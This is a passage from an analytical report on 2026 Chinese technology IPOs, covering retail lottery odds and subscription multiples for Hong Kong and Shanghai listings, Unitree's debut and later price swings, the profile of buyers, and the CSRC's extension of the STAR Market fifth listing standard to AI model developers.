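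Steven Leung of the broker UOB Kay Hian told Chan that many listed companies, especially in AI, were rushing to sell new shares as their six-month lock-ups ended. Leung also said investors were taking profits on AI shares, which hurt the mood for new listings.

Zhipu's and Biren's July placings raised HK$38.5 billion between them, more than one and a half times as much as Luxshare's IPO. The placings went to selected investors, so they would have used up more of institutions' money than individuals'. This is consistent with individuals still applying for IPO shares in huge numbers while prices often fell once trading began.

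Seven companies listed on 9 July, and the results for four of them show that the retail subscription multiple was not very informative. The multiples (before any clawback) and allotment odds come from Hong Kong Economic Journal's *新股IPO丨7股明掛牌 立訊精密中籤率100%*.

| Listed on 9 July | Retail multiple | Chance of getting a lot, for someone who applied for one | First-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiyunshan Food (fruit snacks) | 1,688 | 0.09% | more than +162% |
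| Rigol (measuring instruments) | 357 | 8% | −37% |
| Three-Circle (advanced materials) | 327 | 0.69% | +4.7% |
| Luxshare | 3.8 | 100% | −1.5% |

Rigol and Three-Circle had almost the same multiple but performed very differently on their first day of trading. Institutional orders did not predict first-day performance any better. Institutions applied for only about one and a half times the Qiyunshan shares available to them, and those shares more than doubled, while Momenta's shares did not rise despite much larger institutional orders.

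Rigol already had shares on the STAR Market, so an existing mainland price doesn't protect buyers from a steep fall. It discourages them from paying more than that, but nothing forces the discount to stay small.

Someone who applied for one lot of each of the four could expect to lose money. Luxshare cost every successful one-lot applicant HK$98. An 8% chance of losing HK$1,718 on Rigol adds an average loss of HK$137, and Three-Circle reduces the total by about HK$3, leaving HK$232. The chance of getting a lot of Qiyunshan was 0.09%, so that lot would have had to gain more than HK$250,000 to offset the expected loss. Brokers' fees and loan interest would add to the loss. In Shanghai, applying for Moore Threads, MetaX and CXMT had cost nothing, and every successful applicant who sold on the first day had made a large profit.

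## Unitree: 9.8 million orders, then a fall of more than 40%

Two weeks after CXMT's debut, individuals in Shanghai could enter another free lottery for a popular technology share, but this time very few shares were available. Unitree, a robot maker based in Hangzhou, took applications on 10 August and began trading on 19 August. Its first-day return was 460%, almost the same as CXMT's 466%. By 24 August the price was 45% below its peak, and fund managers were arguing over whether the offer price or the market price had been wrong.

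### Why a robot maker counted as an AI company

Unitree sells four-legged and humanoid robots. It shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, or 32.4% of the world total, according to market research cited in Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges nearly 630% on Shanghai market debut* (2026). Its robots had danced at the Spring Festival Gala, one of the world's most-watched variety shows, so many small investors knew the product.

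Investors counted Unitree as an AI company because it works on "embodied intelligence", the branch of AI in which a machine perceives its surroundings and acts on them physically. When the STAR Market's listing committee approved the IPO on 1 June, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called it the first "embodied artificial intelligence" listing on the mainland. Private investors were already keen on the field, whose start-ups closed at least 217 funding deals worth more than $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to ARC Group.

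Unitree planned to spend part of the IPO money on AI models for its robots. The AI developer DeepSeek bought 933,400 shares for about 141 million yuan and agreed to hold them for three years. Their partnership would let Unitree use DeepSeek's expertise to build those models, according to The Straits Times' *Unitree IPO 5,526 times subscribed by retail investors* (2026). DeepSeek's shares amounted to about 0.23% of the company. The 2.31% stake reported by the newspaper is DeepSeek's share of the offering.

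The AI label described Unitree's plans better than its sales. Less than 10% of its 2025 revenue came from industrial uses, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by The Robot Report. Caixin Global (2026) reports that investors saw Unitree as a leader in hardware but doubted its software, and that critics called current robots oversized toys that depend on remote control or preset programs. Unitree has launched new models and, since September 2025, has hosted challenges in which outside developers supply the robot's "brain". These challenges may be a good way to find better software, but they also suggest that Unitree's own is not yet good enough.

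Unlike Zhipu and MiniMax, Unitree was profitable. Its revenue grew from 159 million yuan in 2023 to nearly 1.7 billion in 2025. Growth slowed to 68% in the first quarter of 2026, and adjusted net profit fell 53% to 40 million yuan.

### The offering and its two subscription multiples

Unitree sold 40.45 million new shares, 10% of the company after the offering, at 150.80 yuan each. It raised about 6.1 billion yuan ($900 million), more than the 4.2 billion it had originally sought. One lot of 500 shares cost 75,400 yuan (about $11,100), more than 17 times the price of a CXMT lot.

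The offer price valued Unitree at 61 billion yuan, or 219 times its 2025 earnings. Less than a week earlier, Chinese investment banks had widely estimated that its value could exceed 40 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). The price was well above what many people had expected, though critics later called it too low.

News reports gave two very different retail subscription multiples, one above 8,000 and the other 5,526. Both are correct. Gasgoo's *19,414 Winning Numbers, Unitree Robotics Announces Lottery Results* (2026) summarises the company's allotment filing, and the figures there are enough to check them:

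- **Before clawback:** individuals applied for 53.64 billion shares, and the retail tranche contained 6.471 million. The multiple was about 8,288.
- **After clawback:** 3.24 million shares moved over from the institutions, which made the retail tranche 9.71 million. The multiple was about 5,526, which is also the inverse of the winning rate of 0.0181%.

The retail tranche was small partly because of a rule based on a company's total number of shares. Strategic investors took 20% of the offering, and individuals started with only 20% of the rest because Unitree would have 404.5 million shares after the sale, above the rule's threshold of 400 million. With 1.2% fewer total shares, Unitree could have started the retail tranche at 30%, and a third more lottery numbers would have won.

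CXMT's applicants had also received the shares that strategic investors left over, as well as the over-allotment. Unitree's applicants got neither.

### The odds

The lottery had 19,414 winning numbers for 9.78 million accounts, or about one for every 504 accounts. Shanghai capped each person's application at 6,000 shares, or 12 lottery numbers. An applicant with all 12 had about a 0.22% chance of winning, or one in 460.

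An investor could get at most 12 numbers in the Unitree lottery, and 60,000 yuan of Shanghai shares was enough to get all 12. Anyone allowed to trade on the STAR Market had probably once had several times that in their account. An investor with 500,000 yuan of Shanghai shares could enter the CXMT lottery with 100 numbers but the Unitree lottery with only 12.

Most people seem to have applied for as many shares as they could, since the average application was for about 5,500, over 90% of the cap. Unitree's multiple therefore mostly reflected the number of applicants and the very small number of shares available.

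Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Draws Massive Investor Interest* (2026) quotes an investor whose friends had set aside 1.5 million yuan to apply for the maximum. Applicants didn't need to set money aside, because they paid only if they won. Even in the unlikely event that all 12 of an applicant's numbers won, the shares would have cost about 905,000 yuan.

The comparison with CXMT shows how little the multiple reveals about demand:

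| | CXMT | Unitree |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that applied | 9.43 million | 9.78 million |
| Value of the shares applied for | 7.1 trillion yuan | 8.1 trillion yuan |
| Value of the retail tranche after clawback | 33.4 billion yuan | 1.5 billion yuan |
| Retail multiple before clawback | 244 | 8,288 |
| Retail multiple after clawback | 212 | 5,526 |
| Most lottery numbers per applicant | about 1,337 | 12 |
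| Winning rate per number | 0.47% | 0.018% |
| Average first-day profit per applicant | about 16,500 yuan | about 690 yuan |

Only 4% more accounts applied for Unitree shares than for CXMT shares, yet Unitree's subscription multiple before clawback was 34 times as high. Nearly all of the difference came from the small number of Unitree shares on offer.

The last row averages the winners' profit at the first close over everyone who applied. Entering the CXMT lottery was worth about 24 times as much as entering Unitree's, but slightly fewer people did it, as one would expect if people enter because it costs nothing, without thinking much about the odds. Headlines before the draw had said that one Unitree lot could earn 200,000 yuan. The average was 690 yuan, which is still a good return for a few minutes' work.

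### The debut

Unitree opened on 19 August at its peak of 1,100 yuan, up 629%, which valued the company at 444.9 billion yuan (about $66 billion). The shares closed at 845 yuan, up 460%, according to eWeek's *Unitree Robotics Soars More Than 600% in Shanghai Debut* (2026). Anyone who bought at the opening price was down 23% by the close.

Dina's report for The Next Web contrasts Unitree's 460% gain with an average first-day gain of 226% for new Chinese shares over the past three years. Unitree looks less unusual beside the STAR Market listings that preceded it in 2026. Their gains averaged 466%, but a few very large ones pulled that figure up, and the median was 289%.

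A winning lot had gained nearly 475,000 yuan at the opening price and 347,100 yuan ($51,000) at the close. *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (Ma, 2026) described the first figure as an opening-day record for companies listed under China's registration system. The record must refer only to opening prices, because one lot in the laser maker Precilasers had been up more than 550,000 yuan at one point on the previous day, according to China Daily's *Unitree raises hopes of mega market debut* (2026).

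Institutions did much of the first-day selling. Investors traded 23.16 billion yuan of Unitree shares that day, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026). Since no trade was above 1,100 yuan, at least 21 million shares changed hands. Lottery winners owned only 9.7 million, and buyers could not resell until the next day, so institutions must have sold at least 11 million, about half of the 22.65 million they had received. The true figure is probably higher because most trades were below the peak price.

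At CXMT's debut, by contrast, lottery winners held most of the tradable shares and did most of the selling. Institutions had a much larger part of Unitree's offering and could evidently sell most of it immediately.

### The price since August

The fall of more than 40% took four trading days, including the first. Unitree lost another 18.7% on its second day and closed at 687 yuan. On 24 August it closed at 603.08 yuan, according to Yicai's *China's Unitree Loses Nearly USD15 Billion in Market Cap*. None of these daily falls exceeded the usual 20% limit, so only the jump depended on the exemption for new shares.

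Reports of the loss vary because they start from different prices. Yicai reports a fall of $15 billion from the first close. *China's robot champion rose 460%. Then it fell 45%* (Dina, 2026) gives $30 billion from the peak, which overstates what most buyers lost. The first day's trading value and the proportion of tradable shares that changed hands imply that buyers that day paid at least 839 yuan on average. A buyer at that price was down about 28% by 24 August.

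The shares kept falling for almost two months. They dropped below 550 yuan, half their peak, on 2 September and reached a low of 404.03 yuan on 15 October, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan*. By then, first-day buyers had lost more than half their money, much as buyers of the winter's chip listings had.

The price then doubled. It briefly touched 809 yuan on 10 November, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026), and fell to about 590 before the end of the following week. On 23 November it rose by the daily limit of 20% to 708 yuan. Zhang (2026), in *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally*, attributed the rise to policy support and optimism about the industry. Shares in several other robot companies also rose by their daily limits that day, and the wider market recovered.

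Unitree's shares rose nearly 10% on 30 November before falling back to 818.25 yuan in the early afternoon, according to Eastmoney's *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (2026). The rise must have taken the price above 845 yuan, so people who had bought at the first day's close and still held their shares were briefly in profit.

That same day, China announced export controls on some legged robots, effective from 29 December. Li (2026) reports in *中國出手封鎖機器人出口！機器狗、AI 核心技術全列管 宇樹科技股價重挫8％* that a robot may need a licence if it weighs at least 80 kilograms with its battery and rated load, moves at 20 kilometres an hour or more, or works in extreme heat or cold. The controls also cover some joints, software and technology.

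The rules could matter a lot to Unitree, which earned over 40% of its 2025 revenue abroad. Two days before its debut, it had unveiled a robot that runs at 12.66 metres per second, or about 46 kilometres an hour, more than twice the speed threshold. The rules involve a licence requirement rather than a ban, and it is not known how much of Unitree's overseas revenue comes from robots above the thresholds.

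By midday on 1 December the shares were down 7.87% at 747.12 yuan, according to Lin (2026) in *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？*. The table compares buyers' results at that price, before trading costs.

| Bought Unitree at | Price (yuan) | Return to 1 December 2026 | Gain or loss on 500 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 150.80 | +395% | +298,160 yuan |
| 19 August, opening price and peak | 1,100 | −32% | −176,440 yuan |
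| 19 August, close | 845 | −12% | −48,940 yuan |
| 20 August, close | 687 | +9% | +30,060 yuan |
| 24 August, close | 603.08 | +24% | +72,020 yuan |
| 15 October, record low | 404.03 | +85% | +171,545 yuan |
| 10 November, intraday high | 809 | −8% | −30,940 yuan |

Lottery winners still had a profit of about $44,000 per lot, though they would have made more by selling on the first day. Investors who bought Unitree at the first day's close had done better than those who did the same with CXMT, who were down 20% in early December. The comparison depends heavily on the date, because the Unitree buyers were down 52% in mid-October.

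People who bought a few days after the debut, when newspapers were writing about a bubble, were in profit by December if they held their shares through a further fall of about a third. It is hard to say how many did.

### Was the offer price wrong, or the market price?

Dong Baozhen, chair of the Beijing asset manager Lingtong Shengtai, said of the offer price and the debut price that "either one of them must be wrong", and thought the mistake was the debut price. In this view, investors got carried away by a story about a technological revolution, and a first-day price mostly reflects their mood.

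Unitree's defenders largely accepted this. Tian Feng, a former head of an industry research institute at the AI company SenseTime, called the fall "a return to rational pricing" and said it did not mean that the business was getting worse (Zhang, 2026, *Unitree's post-IPO stock pullback tests how investors value humanoid robot pioneer commercialization*). But if a price 45% lower is rational, the people who paid the higher price overpaid. Tian defended the company but in effect conceded most of Dong's point about the debut.

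Other critics blamed the way the offer price was set. Chinese exchanges give guidance on IPO prices, which leaves banks less room to respond to strong demand, according to The Standard's *China robot maker Unitrees post listing slump sparks bubble fears*. A low offer price gives the small investors who win shares some protection against later falls, though.

For Unitree, that protection reached very few people. At the first close, the new shares were worth 28.1 billion yuan more than buyers had paid for them, over four times what the company raised. The gain was divided like this:

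- **Institutions:** 15.7 billion yuan.
- **Lottery winners:** 6.7 billion yuan, from 19,414 lots.
- **Strategic investors:** 5.6 billion yuan, on shares they could not yet sell.

So individuals got about a quarter of the gain, and more than 99% of those who applied got nothing. A higher offer price would have given Unitree some of this money. It would probably not have affected people who bought on the first day much, unless it changed what they were willing to pay.

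The later prices support both complaints to some extent. Even at their October low, Unitree's shares traded 168% above the offer price. At that October price, the company could have raised the same 6.1 billion yuan by selling 15 million shares instead of 40 million. The offer price therefore seems to have been well below what investors would pay. The debut price looked far too high in October, but much less so at the end of November, when the shares briefly rose back above their first close. The peak of 1,100 yuan is harder to defend, since the shares had not returned to it by early December.

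All of these market prices came from trading in a small part of the company's shares. Earlier shareholders and strategic investors could not sell, which left between 25 and 32 million shares, or 6% to 8% of the total, available to trade. The price of those shares also determined the reported value of the other 92% or more.

A hedge fund manager named Yuan took the criticism further, saying that limits on short selling make pump-and-dump schemes possible in new Chinese shares, in which some holders drive up the price and then sell to latecomers. In Yuan's example, a share worth 10 yuan could open at 100 and slide for years. Industry insiders quoted by Global Times said instead that Unitree had scarcity value as the only humanoid robot maker on the mainland market, and that the price adjusted once enthusiasm returned to normal.

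The trading figures are not enough to tell which is right. Institutions sold heavily into the first-day demand, but any sensible holder would sell at a very high price, so their selling does not show that anyone manipulated it. At least 21 million shares changed hands that day, so the high price did not come from a few unusual trades. Unitree's price recovered within months instead of sliding for years, but that does not rule out manipulation on the first day.

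As with Zhipu, the small number of tradable shares helps explain the size of the swings but not their direction, since that number probably changed little between August and November. Unitree's scarcity value may also fade, because Leju Robotics and Deep Robotics are pursuing IPOs and their rival AgiBot has begun preparing to list in Hong Kong.

### The risk to people who bought after listing

One retail investor who lost money on Unitree wrote in a blog post that they supported Chinese innovation but that wealth should not concentrate so quickly at small investors' expense. Semafor's *Unitree post-IPO slide ignites bubble concerns* (2026) also reported that the fall had hurt retail investors. Some of them had presumably applied for shares at 150.80 yuan, lost in the lottery, and then bought from the winners or the institutions at five or more times that price.

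Market observers quoted in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026) called the drop a normal adjustment after an "extremely hot" offering. They also rightly said that a high subscription multiple does not guarantee a company's deliveries or commercial prospects, but this came after the debut. Before the debut, the multiple of more than 8,000 had been one of the best-known facts about the company, and people could easily think it meant that 8,000 times as many investors wanted the shares at any price.

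Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, was more cautious than many of the buyers. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing, which was under way when the shares began trading, Wang said robots were still too inefficient and too poor at handling unfamiliar tasks for wide use in factories. Wang said a "ChatGPT moment", when the technology suddenly becomes useful to large numbers of people, could be two to ten years away, and that the company was "lagging behind" in real-world applications.

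Reporters interpreted these remarks very differently. Baptista, Park and Chen, in *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*, stressed that the industry was getting closer. A day later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, stressed the wait. A range of two to ten years fits both headlines, but two years and ten years are very different waits for someone who has just paid 845 yuan a share.

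Supporters can point to Unitree's rapidly growing production. The company had made and delivered about 18,000 humanoids by the end of July, and it plans to expand its capacity to 75,000 a year. That capacity would exceed worldwide shipments for 2026, which the research firm Smart Analytics Global forecast at nearly 60,000.

Some of the current demand also comes from the industry itself. China has more than 90 centres that buy humanoids to produce training data for them, many partly funded by local governments and robot makers, according to Financial Times reporting cited by The Robot Report. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, said before the debut that whether Unitree could justify its valuation would depend heavily on orders from factories and other industrial customers. Those customers supplied less than a tenth of its revenue in 2025.

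## Who the buyers were

Entering the Shanghai lotteries carried almost no risk, but people who bought the same shares once trading started could lose half their money within a year.

Some people won shares in the lottery and also bought more on the market. Jwview describes an investor, under the alias Yuan Lai, who won 2,000 CXMT shares and bought another 2,000 on 27 July, when the price dipped to about 39 yuan. By 4 December, the lottery shares had gained about 61,000 yuan and the shares bought on the market almost nothing.

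### The applicants

Luo Yi, a 60-year-old investor from Sichuan, applied for 86,000 CXMT shares as soon as applications opened on 16 July. Luo told Liu that she knew little about the chip industry. Her account manager had encouraged her to apply because such a large offering might give better odds than usual.

Her odds follow from the final winning rate of 0.4714%:

- **Lottery numbers:** 86,000 / 500 = 172. She needed 860,000 yuan of Shanghai shares (about $127,000) to get that many.
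- **Average number of wins:** 172 × 0.004714 = 0.81.
- **Chance of at least one win:** 1 − 0.995286^172, or about 56%.

Because Luo's numbers were consecutive, her true chance was probably somewhat higher, but it can't have been above 81%. The account manager was right about the odds. Winning rates on the STAR Market are usually between 0.02% and 0.05%, according to JRJ's *0.471417%！长鑫科技网上发行中签率公布，若中一签平均或需申购212个配号，对应市值106万元* (2026). At those rates, 172 numbers would have given her a 3% to 8% chance, and in most offerings the cap on applications would have left her with far fewer numbers.

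Her application was also almost exactly the average size. The 9.43 million accounts applied for 816.9 billion shares, or about 86,600 each, so the average applicant owned at least 866,000 yuan of Shanghai stock. Very large shareholders raise that average, and most applicants probably owned less, but they were still mostly people with substantial savings already in the market.

Kevin Chen, a 35-year-old employee of a state-owned company in Shanghai, also applied. He told Liu that winning an allotment of mainland shares usually means making money. Recent results supported this. Securities Times' *C长鑫上市首日获融资买入169.54亿元，占成交额的12.01%* (2026) lists 17 companies that joined the mainland exchanges between 15 June and 27 July, all of which rose by at least 22% on their first day.

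Luo could decide sensibly whether to apply without understanding memory chips, but she would have needed to know much more to decide whether to keep any shares she won or buy more at 49 yuan.

Brokers also seem to have seen a difference between entering the lottery and trading the shares after listing. Their branch staff promoted the lottery, but several firms, including Ping An Securities and Industrial Securities, warned clients about trading after listing (Zhao 2026, *长鑫科技上市首日哪些数据刷A股纪录？*). Industrial Securities told investors to ignore supposed inside price targets and pointed out that a good business doesn't guarantee that its shares will rise on the first day.

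### The people who bought after listing

Lottery winners sold at least 61% of the CXMT shares they had received on the first day, based on Zhao's figure of 2.99 billion shares traded.

One winner, who had expected the shares to open at around 30 yuan, told Jwview they sold at 48 yuan three minutes after trading began. Huang Jiarui, a 28-year-old who works in finance in Shenzhen, won 1,000 shares and sold them immediately. At the opening price, that was a profit of about 40,800 yuan ($6,000). She told Sixth Tone, in *For China's Gen Z Investors, Patriotism Meets Portfolio Math*, that she would wait for the price to fall before buying again.

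The buyers paid an average of about 47.20 yuan a share that day. Those who kept their shares had lost about 17% by 4 December.

It is less clear who the buyers were. Individuals have long done most of the trading on the mainland exchanges. In exchange data from earlier years, they accounted for about 80% of trading volume but owned about 20% of the shares. Large shareholders owned about 60% and rarely traded. If CXMT's first day followed the usual pattern, most of the buyers would have been individuals.

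The size of the orders suggests that much of the buying came from large investors. Securities Times' data service counted 80.1 billion yuan more buying than selling in large orders that day, out of 141 billion yuan of trading. Small orders must therefore have been mostly sales, which fits lottery winners selling a few hundred shares each to much bigger buyers. But order size is only a rough guide to who was buying, because a rich individual can place a large order and a fund can split its order into small ones.

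Investors bought 16.95 billion yuan of CXMT shares with loans from their brokers on the first day, 12% of that day's total purchases. Someone who bought at the first day's closing price and borrowed half the money would have lost 40% of their own money by 4 December, before interest, because the shares had fallen 20%.

Investors across the mainland market opened 139,400 new margin accounts in July, 22% fewer than in June, according to JRJ's *A股2026年累计新开户2281.67万，同比增长超50%* (2026). Total margin debt across the market was still about 2.54 trillion yuan at the end of September, then fell to about 2.35 trillion in October, when the STAR 50 fell 24%.

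### New accounts

Investors opened 28.6 million mainland share accounts in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Sun, *A股年内累计新开2862万户，10个月完成去年一整年开户量！*, 2026). Individuals opened over 99% of them. Investors opened another 2.01 million accounts in November, bringing the total to 30.6 million (Securities Times, *2026年11月A股新开户201.28万户*, 2026).

| Month of 2026 | New accounts | Events |
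|---|---|---|
| January | 4.92 million | Biren, Zhipu and MiniMax list in Hong Kong |
| February | 2.52 million | Lunar New Year holiday |
| March | 4.60 million | |
| April | 2.49 million | |
| May | 2.77 million | |
| June | 2.86 million | Zhipu reaches its record high |
| July | 2.66 million | CXMT lists and technology shares fall |
| August | 2.40 million | Unitree lists |
| September | 1.91 million | |
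| October | 1.50 million | The STAR 50 falls 24% |
| November | 2.01 million | |

Account openings fell in July despite the summer's listings and kept falling for four months, although July's figure was still 35% higher than a year earlier. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told Sun that openings lag investors' appetite for risk.

Most newcomers could not have bought CXMT or Unitree directly, because the STAR Market still required two years of trading experience, as Zhai and Ren (2026) explain in *942万人争抢长鑫3.6万亿盛宴，谁套现离场，谁重仓豪赌？*. Someone who opened a first account in 2026 could not enter either lottery and could buy the shares afterwards only through a fund. The account figures are therefore a much better measure of general interest in shares than of demand for these listings.

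Account openings also overstate the number of new investors. Investors opened 27.4 million accounts in 2025, but the market gained only 13.9 million new investors, according to a central securities depository report covered by Yicai Global (2026). The mainland had more than 250 million investors by the end of that year. If the ratio of new investors to new accounts was similar in 2026, roughly 15 million people joined the market between January and November.

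One reason to move savings into shares was the low interest on bank deposits. Huanqiu cited an estimate that about 75 trillion yuan of household deposits with terms of a year or more would mature in 2026. Some banks had also stopped offering long-term deposits at higher rates, as Ma (2026) reported in *Why are Chinese savers moving money out of banks and into tech stocks?*

Once in the market, retail investors had good reason to look at technology. The average mainland share rose 8% in the first half of 2026, but the median share fell 15%, according to National Business Daily's *上交所最新披露！上半年A股新开2016.13万户，同比增长60%* (2026). A small number of big winners pulled up the average. Trading was also concentrated in technology, which accounted for 19 of the 20 most traded shares, according to Yicai's *Chinese Equity Market Turnover Doubles in First Half on Tech Stocks* (2026).

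### Young and old

People born in the 1990s and 2000s opened more than 45% of the new accounts in 2025, Sixth Tone reported. About three in ten investors were under 30, according to a study by Ping An Securities and the Hurun Research Institute, and that proportion had roughly doubled since September 2024.

Lu Xiaomeng of Fudan University told Sixth Tone that older investors tended to rely on financial news and account managers, as Luo did, while younger ones followed market data, influencers and AI analysis on their phones. Huang estimated that patriotism and confidence in China together had about a 30% influence on her decisions, but 80% of her portfolio was in American technology shares.

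Older investors were turning to technology too. Fang Yan'an, who is in his late 70s and has traded mainland shares for more than 30 years, told Ma (2026) that "foam is the best bit of a beer", meaning that he bought technology shares while they were rising fast. He cited government support for the industry, its importance in competition between countries, and the prospect that research would lead to products and higher earnings, and said he was prepared to hold the shares for the long term. Other older investors were frustrated with slow gains in large, established companies.

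Ma writes that several leading technology shares had risen more than tenfold in two years, and that millions of individuals had faith in the sector. Neither figure measures how much of the money came from older people. The article, which some readers may have taken as encouragement to buy, appeared on Sunday 12 July. The STAR 50 lost 16.9% over the next five trading days.

There are no data on the ages of people who applied for CXMT or Unitree shares or bought them on the first day. The available age figures cover everyone who opened an account or owned shares, and applicants had to be more experienced than that group as a whole.

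### The institutions

The hedge fund High-Flyer, which DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng co-founded, was one of the best-known institutional bidders for CXMT. Liu reported that more than 150 of High-Flyer's fund products submitted valid bids at 8.78 yuan a share, 1.4% above the final price of 8.66 yuan.

That bid is weak evidence of what High-Flyer thought CXMT was worth. Because the underwriters remove the highest bids and every buyer pays the same final price, the safest bid is slightly above the price that everyone else is likely to settle on. High-Flyer could have expected the shares to trade at 40 yuan and still bid 8.78.

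Institutions with valid bids got far more shares than individuals did. JRJ's *长鑫科技上市首日公募账面浮盈近500亿元 私募约65亿元* (2026) gives the totals, from which the averages follow:

| | CXMT shares received | Average per account | Paper gain at the first close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds | 1.234 billion | about 228,000 | 49.8 billion yuan |
| Private funds | 161 million | about 65,000 | 6.5 billion yuan |
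| Individual applicants | 3.851 billion | about 408 | 155 billion yuan |

High-Flyer's paper gain was about 620 million yuan. Zhai and Ren counted 194 of Liang's funds and put the gain at over 700 million, so they probably included funds that the other reports left out. Some of the gain belongs to individuals, because private funds invest for wealthy clients. Total assets in Chinese private funds had reached a record for the 12th month in a row, according to Dake Liu's *Chinese investors pour US$1.2 trillion into private securities funds* (2026).

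Mutual funds also manage savings for individuals, and they had much more to lose in July. No total for their losses is available, but the market's fall gives an idea of the scale. In the week of 13 July, an index of all STAR Market shares fell 17.5%, and the companies ended the week worth 13.0 trillion yuan, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. That implies a loss of about 2.7 trillion yuan. If mutual funds owned more than about 2% of those shares, as they almost certainly did, they lost more that week than they gained on CXMT's first day. Most of that gain was also in shares they could not yet sell.

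Unitree's strategic investors differed from other buyers because they had business reasons to invest and could not sell soon. Besides DeepSeek, they included the investment arms of China National Petroleum, China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom, according to The Straits Times. On 1 December DeepSeek's Unitree shares were worth about 557 million yuan more than it had paid, but most of its three-year lock-up remained.

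### What foreign and mainland investors could buy

Foreign investors had easier access to the Hong Kong listings. Anyone with an account at a Hong Kong broker can buy shares listed in the city, and many can also apply for shares in new offerings. However, companies often exclude residents of certain countries from their public offers.

In Shanghai, qualified foreign institutions can help set the offer price and receive shares in the institutional part of an offering. Other foreign institutions can buy eligible shares through Stock Connect after they list. When the exchanges added STAR Market shares to Stock Connect in 2021, they allowed only professional institutional investors to trade them through it, so foreign individuals abroad mostly need to invest through a fund.

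South Koreans were buying exchange-traded funds that follow Chinese technology and chip shares, according to Global Times' *Foreign investors' holdings of Chinese A-shares hit record high in first half* (2026). Foreign holdings of mainland shares in all industries reached a record of more than 4 trillion yuan ($588 billion) in the first half of the year.

Mainland residents can use Stock Connect to buy Hong Kong shares, but only ones that already trade there. When the link opened in 2014, individuals needed at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts to use it. To apply for Zhipu or MiniMax shares in January, mainland investors instead needed an account with a broker outside the mainland and money there to pay for the shares. Those who had neither could buy Zhipu only after it became eligible for the link, at the market price.

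In the week of CXMT's debut, investors coming through Hong Kong traded 746.9 billion yuan of Shanghai shares over the Shanghai–Hong Kong trading link, and mainland investors traded 295.1 billion yuan of Hong Kong shares, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. These totals cover all companies and don't separate individuals from funds.

### Who gained and who lost

The largest gains from CXMT went to people and organisations that had owned it before the IPO, though none of them could sell yet. At the opening price, companies owned by the city of Hefei held shares worth about 1.1 trillion yuan, and Alibaba had a paper gain of more than 160 billion, according to Zhai and Ren. Alibaba alone had gained about as much as all the lottery winners combined. About 35% of CXMT's staff, or 6,760 employees, also held shares through company plans.

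The gains of lottery winners are well documented because every winner paid the same price, but losses are much harder to trace. First-day buyers of CXMT would have lost about 24 billion yuan in total if none of them had sold by 4 December. But many must have sold earlier, some near 59 yuan in August, and whoever bought from them bore the later losses.

Calculating what individuals as a group gained or lost would require records of each account's purchases and sales. The public figures for CXMT and Unitree don't divide first-day buyers into individuals and institutions, let alone by wealth or experience. The Hong Kong figures don't either, and they also omit the interest individuals paid on loans for shares they never received.

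## What regulators in Beijing and Hong Kong said and did

In 2026, mainland regulators wanted the stock market to fund technology companies and prices to stay steady. In January the CSRC, the mainland's securities regulator, made stability a core objective for the year and promised to prevent sharp swings, according to Xinhua's *China's securities regulator stresses market stability in 2026 work plan* (2026). A week later, policy advisers quoted in MNI's *China Eyes More Tech IPOs, State Funds To Curb Volatility* (2026) expected Beijing to favour technology companies even more when approving listings, and expected state funds to keep trading to dampen the market's movements. The CSRC acted on technology funding in June and on price stability in July.

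### The fifth listing standard

Until the summer, most Chinese AI companies that went public did so in Hong Kong. The research firm Kharon (2026) counted 27 AI-related listings in roughly the first five months of the year, 23 of them in Hong Kong.

On 17 June CSRC chairman Wu Qing spoke at the Lujiazui Forum, a finance conference in Shanghai. Wu said the STAR Market would extend its fifth listing standard to AI and that the CSRC would actively support good developers of large models in going public, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026).

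The STAR Market has several sets of entry requirements, and only the fifth has no minimum for revenue or profit. According to Yicai Global's *Investment Bankers Deny Rumors of Tighter IPO Scrutiny for Unprofitable Firms* (2026), a company using this set has to show instead that its market could be large, that it has reached a milestone in its work, and that central government authorities have approved its core business or product. When the board opened in 2019, it also needed an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan.

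The policy was a year old by the time of Wu's speech. The CSRC had already decided in June 2025 to open the fifth standard to AI, commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis, according to the Shanghai exchange's drafting note. What the exchange added in June 2026 was a detailed set of tests, Guideline No. 10, which took effect immediately. A developer of AI models must meet these conditions:

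- Its main business is developing large models itself, or selling services or applications based on them.
- Its technology is among the best in the industry. The evidence can include a model's size, capability, robustness and safety, and its rankings over the past year in the main Chinese and foreign evaluations.
- At least one of its models is already on the market and in large-scale use, judged by such things as the number of users, how often customers call on the model, and download rankings.
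- It has the government approvals that its products need, and it follows the rules on data, intellectual property and technology exports.
- It has a large potential market and a definite plan for making money.

The prospectus must warn investors that research may fail or sales may disappoint. It must also tell them whether experienced institutional investors have bought shares in the company.

The guideline contains no figures for users, rankings or sales, which leaves the exchange a lot of discretion. A company can't be sure in advance that it qualifies, and the exchange can become stricter or more lenient without changing the rules.

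The extension also mattered less than the headlines suggested, because loss-making companies could already list on the STAR Market if they had enough revenue, as Moore Threads and MetaX did in December 2025. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan, close to the 743 million MetaX had in the year before it listed, so Zhipu might not need the fifth standard. The extension mainly helps developers with a popular model and very little revenue.

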